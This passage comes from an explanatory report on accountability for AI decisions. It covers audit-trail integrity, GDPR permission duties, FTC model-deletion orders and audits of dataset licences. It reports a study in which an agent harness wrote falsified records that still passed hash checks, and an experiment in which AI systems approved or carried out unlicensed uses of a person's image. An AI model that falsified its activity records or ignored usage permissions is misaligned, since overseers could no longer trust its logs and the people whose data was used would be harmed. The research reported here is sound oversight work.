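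If a vendor trained the model, the lender may not be allowed to see the vendor's log. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that the vendor give the lender a signed reference to the relevant event and a few harmless fields, such as the model's version and hash. An auditor could then confirm that the two logs fit together, but anyone who wanted to examine the data would still have to ask the vendor.

Some designs link the files more tightly. Nirujan and colleagues describe one that combines the hashes of the dataset, the processing code, the settings and the trained model into a single Merkle root, and records it on a ledger shared by several parties. Changing any of the files changes the root. Like the hash of a single file, the root doesn't prove that the training run used those files. Proving that requires evidence about the computation itself.

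### Tracing one person's data

A dataset hash covers the whole file, so it would be of limited use to Mr B, an earlier borrower who wants to know whether the lender trained credit-v7 on his loan. Chen, Liu and Fayek (2026), in *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines*, built a system that logs what happens to each record during training. It replaces the person's identifier with a hash and logs whether the record went into the training, validation or test set, and when the software used it. It puts these events into a Merkle tree and stores the root on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single participant can rewrite unnoticed.

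The system also estimates how far one record influenced the model's treatment of another. As training proceeds, it saves copies of the model, called checkpoints. At each checkpoint c, it works out the gradient for a record, which is the direction in which small changes to the model's internal numbers would increase its error on that record fastest. It then adds up:

influence of j on i = Σ (gradient for i at c) · (gradient for j at c)

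The dot multiplies the two lists of numbers item by item and sums the results. A positive total means that adjusting the model to fit record j also tended to improve its fit to record i, while a negative total means it tended to worsen that fit.

In a test on 60,000 small photographs, one picture of a deer scored about 9 to 12 for its effect on other deer pictures and about −1.6 for its effect on pictures of frogs, cats and horses. Logging added less than 2 percent to the training time for the photographs, but on two sets of brain scans, from 871 and 582 people, it made each pass through the data take about 2.5 and 2.9 times as long, respectively. Accuracy hardly changed in any of the tests. The logs for the photographs took up about 1.2 gigabytes. That seems manageable for a dataset of this size, but the logs would grow with every record and every pass.

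The history of when the software used his record is probably the useful part for Mr B. The influence scores are harder to apply to credit. Calculating Mr B's influence on Ms A's score requires the model's error on her case, but nobody knows whether she would have repaid, because the lender refused her. The lender could calculate an influence score for each possible outcome, but each would still be an estimate from a few checkpoints. Lodging a hash of the scores protects them from later edits but doesn't make them more accurate.

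Chen and colleagues also assume that the operator runs the logging code as designed. They acknowledge that the system doesn't deal with someone who suppresses an event before the software lodges the root.

### Events that nobody logged

Suppose the ombudsman replays the lender's trail and the last hash matches the one the regulator has held since March. The match establishes the trail's integrity, meaning that nobody has changed those entries since the lender lodged the hash. Against a determined insider, the design secures integrity only with outside anchoring, such as the regulator's copy of the hash. It does not secure three other properties: completeness (the lender logged everything it should have), truth (the entries were correct when written), and causation (one event produced another).

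A log can be incomplete by accident. Shaw tested a system that records each decision about an AI agent's action in a hash chain. In one set of five runs, Shaw set the database to confirm entries before saving them permanently, then crashed it. In total, seven decisions that the system had already sent out disappeared from the log, and every chain still passed its check.

The remedy is to save the record before giving an answer, and to give no answer if the save fails. Shaw crashed, froze and overloaded this version across 70 runs and 155,946 requests, and no decision that reached a user was missing from the log. When the server wasn't busy, writing the record took about 45 percent of its time per decision, and one customer's log could handle about 58 decisions a second on Shaw's laptop. A lender could easily accept this, though a payment network might not.

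The same design also records decisions that nobody received in time. In Shaw's tests, 287 requests got no answer but still appeared in the log. The lender's log might contain a refusal that never reached the underwriter, so an auditor shouldn't treat an entry as proof that somebody acted on it.

Deliberate omission is harder to deal with. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a system for logging what AI agents do, lists completeness as something it does not try to provide. Zhao proves that a log kept by the audited party can't by itself show that it is complete. Suppose the lender claims that an underwriter reviewed every refusal in March. In one case, it refused 900 people and an underwriter reviewed them all. In another, it refused 901, the software sent the extra refusal without review, and nobody logged it. The lender's log is identical in both cases. An auditor who reads only that log must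 reach the same verdict in both, and since the claim is false in one of them, the auditor can't safely confirm it. Signatures and lodged hashes don't help, because the missing refusal was never in the log.

A single authenticated refusal is enough to disprove the claim if the log of reviews is complete and contains no review of it. To confirm the claim, the auditor needs a second record from someone the lender doesn't control. The credit bureau, for example, might log every file it sends. A file request in the bureau's log with no matching score would suggest that the lender had failed to log a decision, and a score with no matching request would suggest that the lender had invented one. The comparison is imperfect because some applicants withdraw after the lender has fetched their file, and the bureau's log would miss any decision made without a file.

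### Entries that were false from the start

If an entry was already false when the software hashed it, the hash only preserves the falsehood. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, demonstrated this with a harness, the software that runs an AI agent and records what it does. They added a hash chain to a harness and then made the harness write false records. In 14 runs it left out the agent's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the agent had never produced. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

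Careful reading is a poor substitute for checking a record against a second one. When Dai and colleagues showed people records of programming tasks, some of them altered in one place, majorities of three readers flagged 37 percent of the altered records and 10 percent of the genuine ones. The researchers also kept their own ledger of what passed between the harness and the AI model. Comparing one set of records with this ledger exposed 64 of 66 alterations, with no false alarms on 84 genuine records.

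The lender could use this method for data that passes between computers. It would work less well for the committee's reasons, which don't pass through any point where an outsider could copy them. An attestation that the lender had a licence for its data is secure evidence that someone made the statement, but an auditor still has to read the licence. A second record can also repeat the first one's mistake. If the bureau had put a stranger's unpaid bill in Ms A's file, its log and the lender's would match, but both would be wrong about her.

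### What caused the refusal

Ojewale and colleagues state that an audit trail shows the order of events and the links between them but does not explain what caused them. In one of their scenarios, a hospital uses an AI assistant to draft notes after patients' visits. Months later, its safety office notices delays in following up abnormal test results, many of them in cases where the doctor had used the assistant. The trail can show which version of the assistant was running and when someone changed its templates. But busy doctors might both use the assistant more and forget more follow-ups, so the hospital would still have to review patients' charts and compare these cases with others to find out whether the assistant caused the delays.

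The trail does preserve what an investigator needs to test what caused a decision. In Ms A's case, the ombudsman can apply the approved threshold to her score and find that the software would not have recommended a refusal. This is strong evidence that the wrong threshold caused the recommendation. It is weaker evidence about what caused the refusal, because an underwriter confirmed the recommendation and might have turned her down anyway. A log entry showing that the underwriter clicked to confirm two seconds after the score appeared would make that less likely, but the ombudsman would still have to ask the underwriter.

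## Why accountability includes the right to use the data

Suppose the lender's audit trail passes every check, but one column in loans-v3 counts the phones and computers each applicant used to log in. The lender's fraud team collected these counts to catch people applying under stolen identities, and the application form mentioned no other purpose. An analyst noticed that people with many devices defaulted more often and joined the column to the loan history.

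The trail could record all of this truthfully without showing that the lender was entitled to use fraud data to decide who gets a loan. Four claims support making the lender answer for that too. The lender holds the facts, so it should have to prove it had the right to use the data. People can't object to a use of their data that they can't see. A regulator that orders a company to delete models needs to know which models used the data. And collecting data unlawfully is wrong even when the resulting decisions are accurate.

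### Who has to prove it

Mr B, the earlier borrower whose loan may be in loans-v3, knows that he filled in a form, but not that his login history went to the analysts or whether anyone asked if that was allowed. If he had to prove that the lender had no right to the data, he would usually lose, even if that were true.

Article 5 of the GDPR requires anyone who decides why and how to use personal data, such as a lender, to follow certain principles, including using the data lawfully and only for limited purposes. Article 5(2) makes the lender responsible for following these principles and for being "able to demonstrate compliance" with them. The ICO's *Documentation*, guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, lists this responsibility first among the legal duties to document an AI system.

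To use data lawfully, the lender needs one of six legal bases, such as consent. If it relies on consent, Article 7(1) requires it to be able to show that the person consented. The Romanian phone company Orange România kept copies of customers' identity documents and produced signed contracts with a ticked box as proof of consent. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice held that such a contract does not prove consent if the company's staff ticked the box before the customer signed.

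Fraud checks usually rest on another basis, the organisation's "legitimate interests", so Article 7(1) wouldn't help Mr B. The rule on purpose limitation, in Article 5(1)(b), might. An organisation must collect personal data for specified, explicit purposes and may not go on to use them in a way that is incompatible with those purposes. Unless the person consents to the new use or a law provides for it, Article 6(4) requires the organisation to weigh several things:

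- how closely the new purpose is linked to the old one
- the context in which it collected the data, including its relationship with the people concerned
- how sensitive the data are
- what the new use could do to those people
- any safeguards, such as encryption

On these facts the lender would probably lose. It could argue that fraud and default are closely linked, since it loses money either way. But someone who logs in from a phone, a work laptop and a library computer would hardly expect this to affect the lender's view of whether they can repay, and they could be refused a loan as a result. The lender would have a much better case if it had reused the counts only to check how well its fraud alarms worked.

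To make either case, the lender needs the wording of the original form, the date of the new use, and a compatibility assessment written before the analysts trained the model. An assessment written in November would be as suspect as a late explanation of the 8 percent threshold. The ICO also advises organisations to record where their data came from, and why and for whom it was first collected.

In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled, in a case about a German asylum file, that an authority's failure to keep the required register of its data processing did not by itself make the processing unlawful or entitle the asylum seeker to have the data erased. The duty to prove compliance therefore doesn't mean that a lapse in record-keeping automatically bars use of the data. If a lender has a valid legal basis but fails to keep the required records, it has broken the law, but Mr B can't make it erase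 his data for that reason alone.

### Missing facts in two copyright cases

In other areas of law, the party that holds the facts doesn't always bear the burden of proof. The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London, alleging that the company had copied millions of Getty's photographs to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. British copyright law covers copying in the United Kingdom, so Getty had to show that the training took place there. It couldn't, and dropped the training claim during the trial in June 2025.

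Getty also argued that the finished model was itself an unlawful copy, which Stability had imported. The High Court rejected this in November 2025 because the model did not store the photographs, and Getty won only narrow points about its trade marks. In December the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on whether a model can be an unlawful copy. The court never decided whether Stability had been entitled to train on the photographs. Whether it could consider that question depended on where the training took place, even though the location makes no difference to the model.

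American law, by contrast, requires a company to prove the facts behind its defence when it relies on fair use, an exception that allows some copying without permission. Three authors benefited from that rule in *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), a June order from the US District Court for the Northern District of California about the training of Anthropic's Claude models.

Anthropic downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books from Books3, a collection of 196,640 books, and from two larger pirate libraries, LibGen and the Pirate Library Mirror. The company later bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. It kept all these files in a central library and selected different subsets to train different models.

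Anthropic argued that the pirated copies were reasonably necessary for training, but it resisted putting on record which copies it had trained on. It told the authors that it couldn't count all its copying. It also gave them a spreadsheet showing what went into various models, then took it back. Judge William Alsup wrote that all deficiencies in the record "must be held against Anthropic".

The gaps in the record did limited damage to Anthropic's defense. The judge accepted the authors' version of the facts about training and still ruled that training was fair use. But hundreds of engineers could copy files from the library, and the judge refused to clear the copies they had made for other purposes because the record about those copies was "too poorly developed".

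The lender therefore has a strong reason to keep permission records wherever a law like the GDPR puts the burden of proof on it. Elsewhere, the claim is only that the law should put the burden on the lender. Getty's experience supports that claim, since a claimant may have no independent way to find out where a company trained its model.

### Objecting to a hidden use

The GDPR gives Mr B several rights that depend on his knowing what the lender does with his data. The lender has to tell him the purpose and legal basis for using the data and, if it got the data from someone else, the source. It must also tell him before it reuses the data for a new purpose. He can then ask for a copy of his data and, in some cases, object to the use on grounds relating to his own situation. These rights are of little use to him if the lender moved the device counts from the fraud team to the analysts without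 telling him.

The photo-storage app Ever offers some evidence that people object when they get the chance. According to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), its maker, Everalbum, switched on face recognition for every user in February 2017 and gave them no way to turn it off. In May 2018 it began asking users in Texas, Illinois, Washington state and the European Union whether they wanted the feature. Its help page implied that everyone had this choice, but users elsewhere didn't get it until April 2019. About 25 percent of the users who answered turned the feature off.

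That figure leaves out everyone who ignored the question. It also concerns a feature that sorted people's albums, whereas Everalbum had been using their photos, without asking them, to develop face recognition that it sold to other businesses. Users might have objected to that more strongly.

Sometimes a company hides its use of people's data. The FTC alleged that the dating site OkCupid gave another company access to nearly three million users' photos, with no contractual limits on what that company could do with them. When a news story revealed that the company had obtained large OkCupid datasets, OkCupid told its users that it was not involved with the company, so users who believed it had no reason to complain.

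This claim is a more direct argument for telling people about a use than for keeping a record of it. A permission record in the lender's own database tells Mr B nothing if he can't see it. Even a published notice may not reach anyone. According to the FTC, the weight-loss app Kurbo, which children as young as eight could use, showed some parents its notice only if they clicked a link buried in a string of other links. The record is still necessary, because the lender can't tell Mr B about a use it has lost track of.

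His objection would also have little effect on anyone else. If the lender removed his row from a dataset of several hundred thousand loans, Ms A's score would hardly change. Changing everyone's scores would take a great many objections, or a regulator acting on behalf of all the borrowers.

### Orders to delete models

In the United States, the FTC has ordered companies to delete data and has made some of them also delete the models they built with it. Lawyers call this algorithmic disgorgement, after the older remedy of making a wrongdoer give up its profits. The law firm Mintz (2024) traces it to the FTC's 2019 case against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained data from Facebook users. The company had to delete any algorithms that originated "in whole or in part" from those data.

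In the next case, Everalbum had extracted millions of faces from users' photos and combined them with public datasets to make four new datasets for developing its face recognition. According to the FTC's complaint, the automated scripts that selected the images skipped photos that were blurry or too small, photos from deactivated accounts and, for three of the four datasets, faces that the software judged to be under thirteen. Everalbum could probably have filtered the photos by permission too, if it had asked for permission and recorded the answers.

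Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, wrote that the order made Everalbum "forfeit the fruits of its deception", as World Privacy Forum's *FTC proposes precedent-setting face recognition settlement* reports. He complained that earlier settlements had let companies keep technology that owed much of its value to improperly obtained data.

The FTC used the remedy again against Kurbo and its parent WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid.

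| Company | What the FTC alleged | What the company had to delete | Main records the order required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everalbum (2021) | Used people's photos for face recognition without proper consent, and kept photos after they closed their accounts | Photos from closed accounts, face data without consent, and models built with users' photos | Sworn statements of deletion, a compliance report, and all records needed to show compliance |
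| WW and Kurbo (2022) | Collected data from children under 13 without proper notice to parents or their consent | Data without parental consent, and models built with data from children | A sworn statement of deletion, an account of how the companies notified parents, and a public schedule for deleting data |
| Rite Aid (2023) | Used face recognition that wrongly flagged shoppers as thieves, without testing its accuracy | Images, and algorithms built with them, including those held by others | A yearly certification by the chief executive, and outside assessments of its data security |

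The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* with Everalbum shows how the remedy works. The order, which the FTC (2021) made final that May, gave Everalbum 30 days to delete the photos from closed accounts. It gave the company 90 days to delete the "face embeddings" (strings of numbers that represent a face) of anyone who hadn't consented, along with "Affected Work Product", meaning any model or algorithm Everalbum had developed even partly with users' photos and other biometric information. Someone at the company had to swear under penalty of perjury that each deletion was complete.

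The Kurbo order used the same broad definition and the same deadline for models, according to *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022). Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) explains that the companies also had to tell the FTC how many accounts had received notice. That would be hard to do without a record of permission for each account.

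Suppose a regulator imposed such an order on the lender because of the device counts. The lender would have to delete credit-v7. But it has replaced the model twice since March, and the later versions may have used datasets that copied the same column. A vendor may also have a copy of loans-v3. The lender could list the affected models in an afternoon if it had good records. Otherwise, it would have to delete every model that might be affected or find an employee willing to swear to a list without knowing whether it was right.

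This is a good practical reason to link datasets to models, though it could also tempt a company to keep vague records in the hope that nobody finds the link. The sworn statement reduces the temptation but depends on the company's honesty. Everalbum had to produce records within ten days if the FTC asked, and the FTC could interview its staff. But the order didn't require an outside technical check that the company had deleted the models.

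The remedy can also be disproportionate. Under a definition that covers models built "in part" with the data, one improper column in an otherwise lawful loan dataset would be enough to require deleting credit-v7. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* describes how the remedy was first applied to unlawfully collected data and has since widened, and discusses when it suits the harm.

Rite Aid's main fault was careless use of facial recognition, which produced thousands of false matches. The system matched some shoppers to people the company had added to its database over incidents thousands of miles away. The FTC also said Rite Aid had conducted many security assessments of its contractors orally and had no documents to back them up, in breach of a 2010 order. The campaign group EPIC, in *FTC's Strong Rite Aid Enforcement Order Is a Warning to Companies*, reads the new order as also requiring strong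 provenance practices.

The Commission now seems less willing to order deletion. At a conference in March 2026, Commissioner Mark Meador said that deleting data and algorithms was among "the more extreme measures" (Hughes and Whitford, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, 2026). The OkCupid settlement, released the same day, required neither deletion nor payment, and a $10 million settlement with Disney over children's privacy also required no deletion. In 2025 the Commission also set aside an earlier order against the AI writing service Rytr, which Hogan Lovells saw as a sign of a lighter approach to AI (*In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation*, 2025).

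The FTC has not entirely stopped ordering companies to delete data. In June 2026 it ordered an education technology company to delete unnecessary data after a breach exposed the information of more than 10.1 million people, according to Mealey's *FTC Orders Education Tech Company To Strengthen Security After Student Data Breach* (2026).

Even without an order, a company may need to know which models to delete. Clarifai, which makes face recognition software, received the OkCupid photos in 2014. The FTC didn't accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing, but in April 2026 the company certified to the Commission that it had deleted the photos. It also said it had deleted the models trained on them, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026). To do that, it had to identify those models up to twelve years after receiving the photos.

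### When the model is accurate

Suppose the device counts do help the lender predict default, so that it refuses fewer people who would have repaid. Mr B could still complain that he gave the information for one purpose and the lender used it for another. The Kurbo case rested on a similar complaint. The FTC objected that the companies had taken children's data without asking their parents, and it would have objected even if the app's advice had been excellent.

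The lender wronged Mr B even if nobody was worse off and some borrowers got loans they would otherwise have missed, because it made a choice that was his to make. Those outcomes carry some weight when the data is a count of devices, but less when it is children's health data or people's faces, where most of us want a say even if no harm follows. In either case, they are at most a reason to make the penalty mild.

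It is harder to decide whether the wrong carries over from the data to the model. Chopra thinks it does, because the model is one of the fruits of the deception. In *Bartz*, Judge Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California treated the two separately. He found that training on the books and scanning the purchased copies were fair use, but that the pirated library was not, and that buying a book later would not absolve Anthropic of having stolen it. He left damages for the pirated library to be decided at trial.

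Anthropic settled before trial, agreeing to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books, and to destroy the pirated files. It didn't have to delete any models. Alsup gave the settlement preliminary approval in September 2025. Because the parties had settled, no appeals court reviewed the ruling that training was fair use.

These outcomes can be reconciled because the companies violated different rights. On Alsup's reading, copyright lets authors object to the making of a library but not to training. Everalbum used people's faces for training without their consent, so building the model was part of the wrong, and deleting it makes more sense.

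The lender is closer to Everalbum. It collected the device counts lawfully but probably had no right to use them as it did, whereas Anthropic had obtained books unlawfully and then used them in a way the court held lawful. A single field marked "lawfully obtained" would mislead readers about either company, so the record has to cover how the organisation got the data and, separately, its right to make each later use.

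### Permission and fairness

The right to use data has little bearing on whether a decision is fair or correct, and this is the obvious objection to including it in accountability. Even if Rite Aid had obtained every image with written consent, blurry photos would still have led to false matches, and staff would still have followed innocent shoppers. Ms A lost her loan because of a mistyped threshold, which no permission record would have prevented.

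The two aims can even conflict. If the lender drops the device counts and its predictions get worse, it may refuse loans to more people who would have repaid. Someone who cares only about correct decisions might reasonably prefer the unlawful model.

That argument supports changing the law on reuse or asking borrowers' permission, but it doesn't excuse the lender from explaining itself. Under Bovens's definition, the actor has to justify its conduct, which here includes taking data for a purpose the lender had not disclosed. A forum can examine both the use of the data and the quality of the decisions, as long as it judges each separately.

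Sometimes the two questions overlap. The Dutch tax authority's use of nationality in its checks on childcare benefits was both unlawful and discriminatory. The original purpose of collecting data can also reveal a weakness in them. The ICO recommends recording this purpose partly to show how relevant the data are to the decision. If the fraud team counted devices only for people who applied online, the column would be empty for everyone who applied at a branch, and the model might treat the gap as a sign of low risk. A reviewer who knew that the column came from the fraud team would be more likely to check for such gaps.

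None of this guarantees Ms A a better outcome. If the lender retrained the model without the device counts, her score could fall from 9.1 to 7 or rise to 11, and Mr B's complaint would be just as strong either way.

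## Recording permission to use data, and how often the record is missing

Mr B complains about what the lender's analysts did with his login history, so a record of where the data came from can't settle his complaint. The lender also needs a permission record, which sets out who gave permission, for which data, operation, purpose and period, on what terms, and how withdrawal takes effect.

### A record for the credit bureau's files

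The lender built loans-v3 partly from files it bought from a credit bureau. Suppose its contract with the bureau originally covered only checks on applicants, and a later amendment allowed training. With these imaginary terms, the record might look like this:

| Field | Checking applicants | Training models |
|---|---|---|
| Who permits | The bureau, in its supply contract | The bureau, in an amendment to the contract |
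| Which data | Each applicant's file on the day of the request | Files of past borrowers, without names or addresses |
| Operation | Fetch the file and score it | Copy files into datasets and train models on them |
| Purpose | Decide that person's application | Predict default on personal loans |
| Period | Three years from 1 January | 1 February to 31 December |
| Terms | A fee for each file; no passing files on | A yearly fee; the bureau may inspect the lender's logs |
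| Withdrawal | 90 days' notice; the lender stops fetching files | 90 days' notice; the lender deletes its training copies and retires the models within a year |

The operation needs its own row because permission to look up a file doesn't extend to training on it. In *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, a review of evidence about AI-made images and video, Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026) ask for similar precision in claims of rights infringement. A claim should name the actor or affected party, the operation, the protected resource, the stage of the process and the institutional context. Otherwise, proof that a dataset contained a picture may be mistaken for proof that a model reproduced it, or that its owner never gave permission. They add that a licence matters only if it applies to the operation in dispute.

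The dates let an auditor compare the permission record with the audit trail. If the trail shows that an engineer registered loans-v3 on 20 January, the lender copied the files twelve days too early, even though it had permission by the time anyone asked.

Withdrawal is the hardest field to fill in. The lender can stop fetching files within a day, but a model already trained on them will keep working. If the contract doesn't cover that case, the two companies will have to argue about it later. Public opt-out registries have a similar gap. Jia and colleagues point out that a registry can record someone's current wishes but not what happened to copies already in circulation.

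The bureau can license its database but can't waive Mr B's rights under the GDPR, so a full record would also include the lender's own legal basis for using his data and the notice he received.

### Why provenance isn't permission

The bureau files would have the same origin, cleaning history and hashes whether or not the bureau had ever signed the amendment. Ren (2026), in *Consent as Continuing Governance*, draws this distinction for AI-made pictures of real people. Ren argues that organisations should check permission at every use instead of collecting it once, and proposes five controls:

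- **Scope:** each use stays within the permitted purpose, channel, period and form.
- **Provenance:** someone can trace the picture and its changes to a recorded origin.
- **Attribution:** the AI origin and the relevant rights information stay with the picture.
- **Settlement:** someone records each use and matches it to the agreed payment.
- **Revocation:** the person can narrow or withdraw permission, with a defined effect.

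Each control has a test. The test for provenance is that adding a provenance record should not change the decision if the permission stays the same.

Ren tested the scope, provenance and revocation controls on five AI systems, from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. Each system received a picture of Ren, a request from a fictional marketing team and a written licence record, and had to allow the request, block it or ask for verification. When the instructions included a rule that any use needs valid permission, the systems read the licence records very well. In the main set they allowed all 60 authorised requests, and across the whole experiment they allowed none of the 540 requests without valid permission.

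Ren also left out the rule and asked only for an advertising brief. The systems wrote the brief in 12 of 75 cases without valid permission. OpenAI's system wrote nine of these and added a caveat about the licence each time.

Ren then put the rule back and varied the provenance record. With no licence on file and no provenance record, the systems allowed none of 29 requests. They allowed 5 of 30 when there was a provenance record, and 8 of 30 when that record also named the requester as the copyright holder of the image file. All 13 wrong approvals involved an AI-generated portrait of Ren. The reasoning each time was that an AI-generated image didn't show a real person, so the rule didn't apply. When the licence record contained an explicit refusal, the systems allowed no requests in 30 runs, even with provenance added.

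The experiment used one person's face and one generated portrait, so it can't show how common this error is, but it does show how the error arises. In nine of the 13 wrong approvals, the same answer listed the request as not authorised. The systems had treated a licence as unnecessary, rather than mistaking the picture's history for one. An analyst at the lender could make the same mistake with a file labelled "anonymised" if its rows still described identifiable borrowers.

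### Missing and mistaken licences

Few public datasets come with anything like the bureau record. Much of the evidence comes from the Data Provenance Initiative, a collaboration of AI researchers and lawyers. Its first audit, *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023), covered 1,858 text datasets from 44 popular collections that developers use for fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a language model to particular tasks. The reviewers looked for the licence each dataset's authors had chosen and compared it with the entries on GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code, three sites where developers look for data.

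The sites listed no licence for 69 to 72 percent of the datasets. After the reviewers searched papers and project pages, the figure fell to about 30 percent. So for many datasets the authors had stated terms that someone downloading the data from one of these sites wouldn't have seen.

Depending on the site, 16 to 29 percent of entries were also too permissive. These figures include blank entries for datasets whose authors had restricted their use. For example, the reviewers found 432 datasets limited to non-commercial or academic use. Hugging Face labelled 122 of them as open to commercial use and listed no licence for another 217. The reviewers suspected that contributors often mistook the accompanying code's licence for the data's licence.

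Even the licence chosen by a dataset's creators may grant more than they have the right to give. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024) extended the audit to nearly 4,000 datasets and checked the terms of the websites and AI models the material came from.

| Share of content | Text | Speech | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dataset's own licence forbids commercial use | 21% | 26% | 33% |
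| At least one source restricts commercial use | 99.8% | 78% | 99% |

For text, the restriction often came from companies such as OpenAI, whose terms forbid using its models' output to build competing models. For speech and video, it often came from websites and social media. Lawyers disagree about whether such terms bind someone who only downloads the finished dataset. The second row therefore shows how much data a careful developer would have to check for permission, which may be far more than the amount used unlawfully.

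Licence terms also disappear as developers build on one another's work. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust the Label*, traced 232,270 chains, each from a dataset to a model trained on it and then to an application using the model. In 62.3 percent of the chains, at least one of the three had no declared licence. Among the rest, permissive licences, which ask for little more than credit, reached the application 95.1 percent of the time, while every type of licence with stricter obligations did so less than 7 percent of the time.

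The model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 has a permissive licence, and 1,656 applications use it. Its developers list 21 training datasets, of which nine have no declared licence and three require anyone who builds on them to keep the same terms. Checking only the model's licence would reveal none of this. The problem is common. When a chain began with a dataset that had no declared licence, the model still had a definite licence 88.8 percent of the time. A licence label can also be false. Books3, the pirated collection in the *Bartz* case, circulated under the permissive MIT licence.

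The study tracked labels and not the full legal terms, and it could include only the 7.1 percent of models on Hugging Face whose developers declare their training data. Nobody knows whether the others are better or worse. Even a correct label may not be enough, because the most common permissive licences require people to pass on the full licence text. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) found in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* that 96.5 percent of datasets with those labels lacked it.

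Disclosure of training data has become less common among the models people download. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), the Initiative's latest study cited here, analyzes Hugging Face's download history. In 2022, 79.3 percent of downloads went to models whose developers disclosed available training data. By 2025, the share had fallen to 39 percent.

### Refusals on the web

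Most web pages don't come with a licence for training, but many site owners post a refusal. They can put it in their terms of service or in robots.txt, a file that lists which parts of a site crawlers (programs that copy web pages in bulk) should avoid.

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024), another audit by the Initiative, studied 14,000 web domains behind three large text collections, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. It used archived copies to follow the sites from 2016 to April 2024. In mid-2023, sites that supplied about 1 percent of the text used robots.txt to block at least one AI organisation's crawler completely. By April 2024 that share had risen to between 5 and 7 percent. Among the largest sources, it rose from under 3 percent to between 20 and 33 percent.

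Terms of service restricted crawling for 45 percent of the text in C4. They often didn't match the site's robots.txt, partly because robots.txt can't express conditions such as "research only". Robots.txt also blocks crawlers by name, so a site owner who wants to keep out every AI company has to know the name of each crawler or block all bots, including search engines. Among C4's largest sources, sites with 25.9 percent of the text blocked OpenAI's crawlers, while sites with 4.1 percent blocked Meta's. It seems unlikely that so many owners objected to OpenAI but not Meta.

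These refusals are hard to apply to older datasets. C4 uses pages that a crawler collected in April 2019, so a ban from 2024 doesn't show that the owner objected in 2019. The owner's silence then doesn't show consent either, and Longpre and colleagues decline to infer it. A useful record would include the collection date and a copy of the site's terms from that day.

Image owners have more places to record a refusal. In *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025) audited samples of CommonPool, a dataset of 12.8 billion image links with captions. They limited the samples to English captions and looked for several signals of refusal.

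| Signal | How common |
|---|---|
| Copyright notice in the caption, the picture or the file's metadata | 2.6% of the images they could still download |
| Watermark | 11% of 955 images they checked by hand (margin of error 9–13%) |
| Site terms that forbid scraping | 60% of images from the 50 largest domains |

In the larger sample, they found a copyright notice or claim for 1.22 million images, which suggests about 122 million in the whole dataset. In the smaller sample, searching captions found 10,585 such images, searching for text inside the pictures found 4,307, and searching the metadata found 108,951. Together the searches found 123,096 separate images, only 747 fewer than the three totals added up, so hardly any image had a notice in more than one place. A developer who checked only the captions would have missed more than nine in ten of these images.

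Software has trouble detecting watermarks that people can easily see. LAION-5B, a similar dataset, includes a score for how likely each image is to have a watermark. At the usual cutoff, only about a third of the flagged images had one, and the score missed nearly half of all watermarked images.

Some permissions are impossible to check in CommonPool because it gives the address of each image file but not of the page where the image appeared. About 46 percent of the images from the largest domains were on servers belonging to hosting and delivery companies, whose terms may be unrelated to the photographer's. Lee and colleagues recommend including the page address, which would take very little effort.

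The format also makes withdrawing permission less effective. CommonPool's links came from Common Crawl, a public web archive whose crawler obeys robots.txt, but many of the linked sites now block that crawler. Lee and colleagues suspect that the owners changed their minds after Common Crawl had copied their pages. Anyone who downloads CommonPool today still fetches images from those sites, using software that doesn't identify itself by the blocked name.

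Publishers have no single agreed signal for stating whether AI developers may use their content. In March 2026 the IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, recommended that publishers use thirteen techniques, which are listed in its *AI preferences and opt-out signals*. Few sites give explicit permission. Zyte, which sells scraping tools, reports in *State of Web Access 2026* (2026) that 12.7 percent of sites block AI crawlers by name, 27.2 percent block all bots, and 1.8 percent expressly allow AI crawlers, while most of the others take no position.

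### Datasheets and machine-readable records

The best-known early attempt to fix poor documentation was *Datasheets for Datasets*, by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and colleagues, which first circulated in 2018. Borrowing from the sheets that manufacturers supply with electronic components, it proposed that a dataset's creators write down why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and processed the data, what uses it suits, and how they distribute and maintain it.

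A datasheet works well for someone choosing one dataset, but a developer who combines hundreds of datasets can't realistically read and merge all their datasheets. Mahari and colleagues therefore built a tool that produces "Data Provenance Cards", structured files that list sources, creators and licences. When someone combines two datasets, software can combine their cards.

Other formats grew out of the software bill of materials, a list of a program's components and their licences. SPDX and CycloneDX, two widely used standards for such lists, now have extensions for AI models and datasets. Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprints of Trust*, reported that a common standard for data provenance was still unfinished.

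A shared format would make records easier to exchange, but it can't supply missing facts. Jewitt and colleagues object that these standards assume the licence information exists and is reliable, and their audit suggests this assumption is usually wrong. A format with only one licence field also couldn't hold most of the lender's bureau record.

### What developers have to publish

The European Union and California now require some developers to publish a summary of their training data. Neither rule would cover the lender's credit model. The EU rule applies to general-purpose models, which can do many tasks, and California's AB 2013, passed in 2024, applies to generative AI, which produces text, images or other content.

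| | EU training-content summary | California's AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | August 2025; August 2027 for older models | January 2026, for systems released or substantially changed since 2022 |
| Form | A fixed template | A "high-level summary" in the developer's own format |
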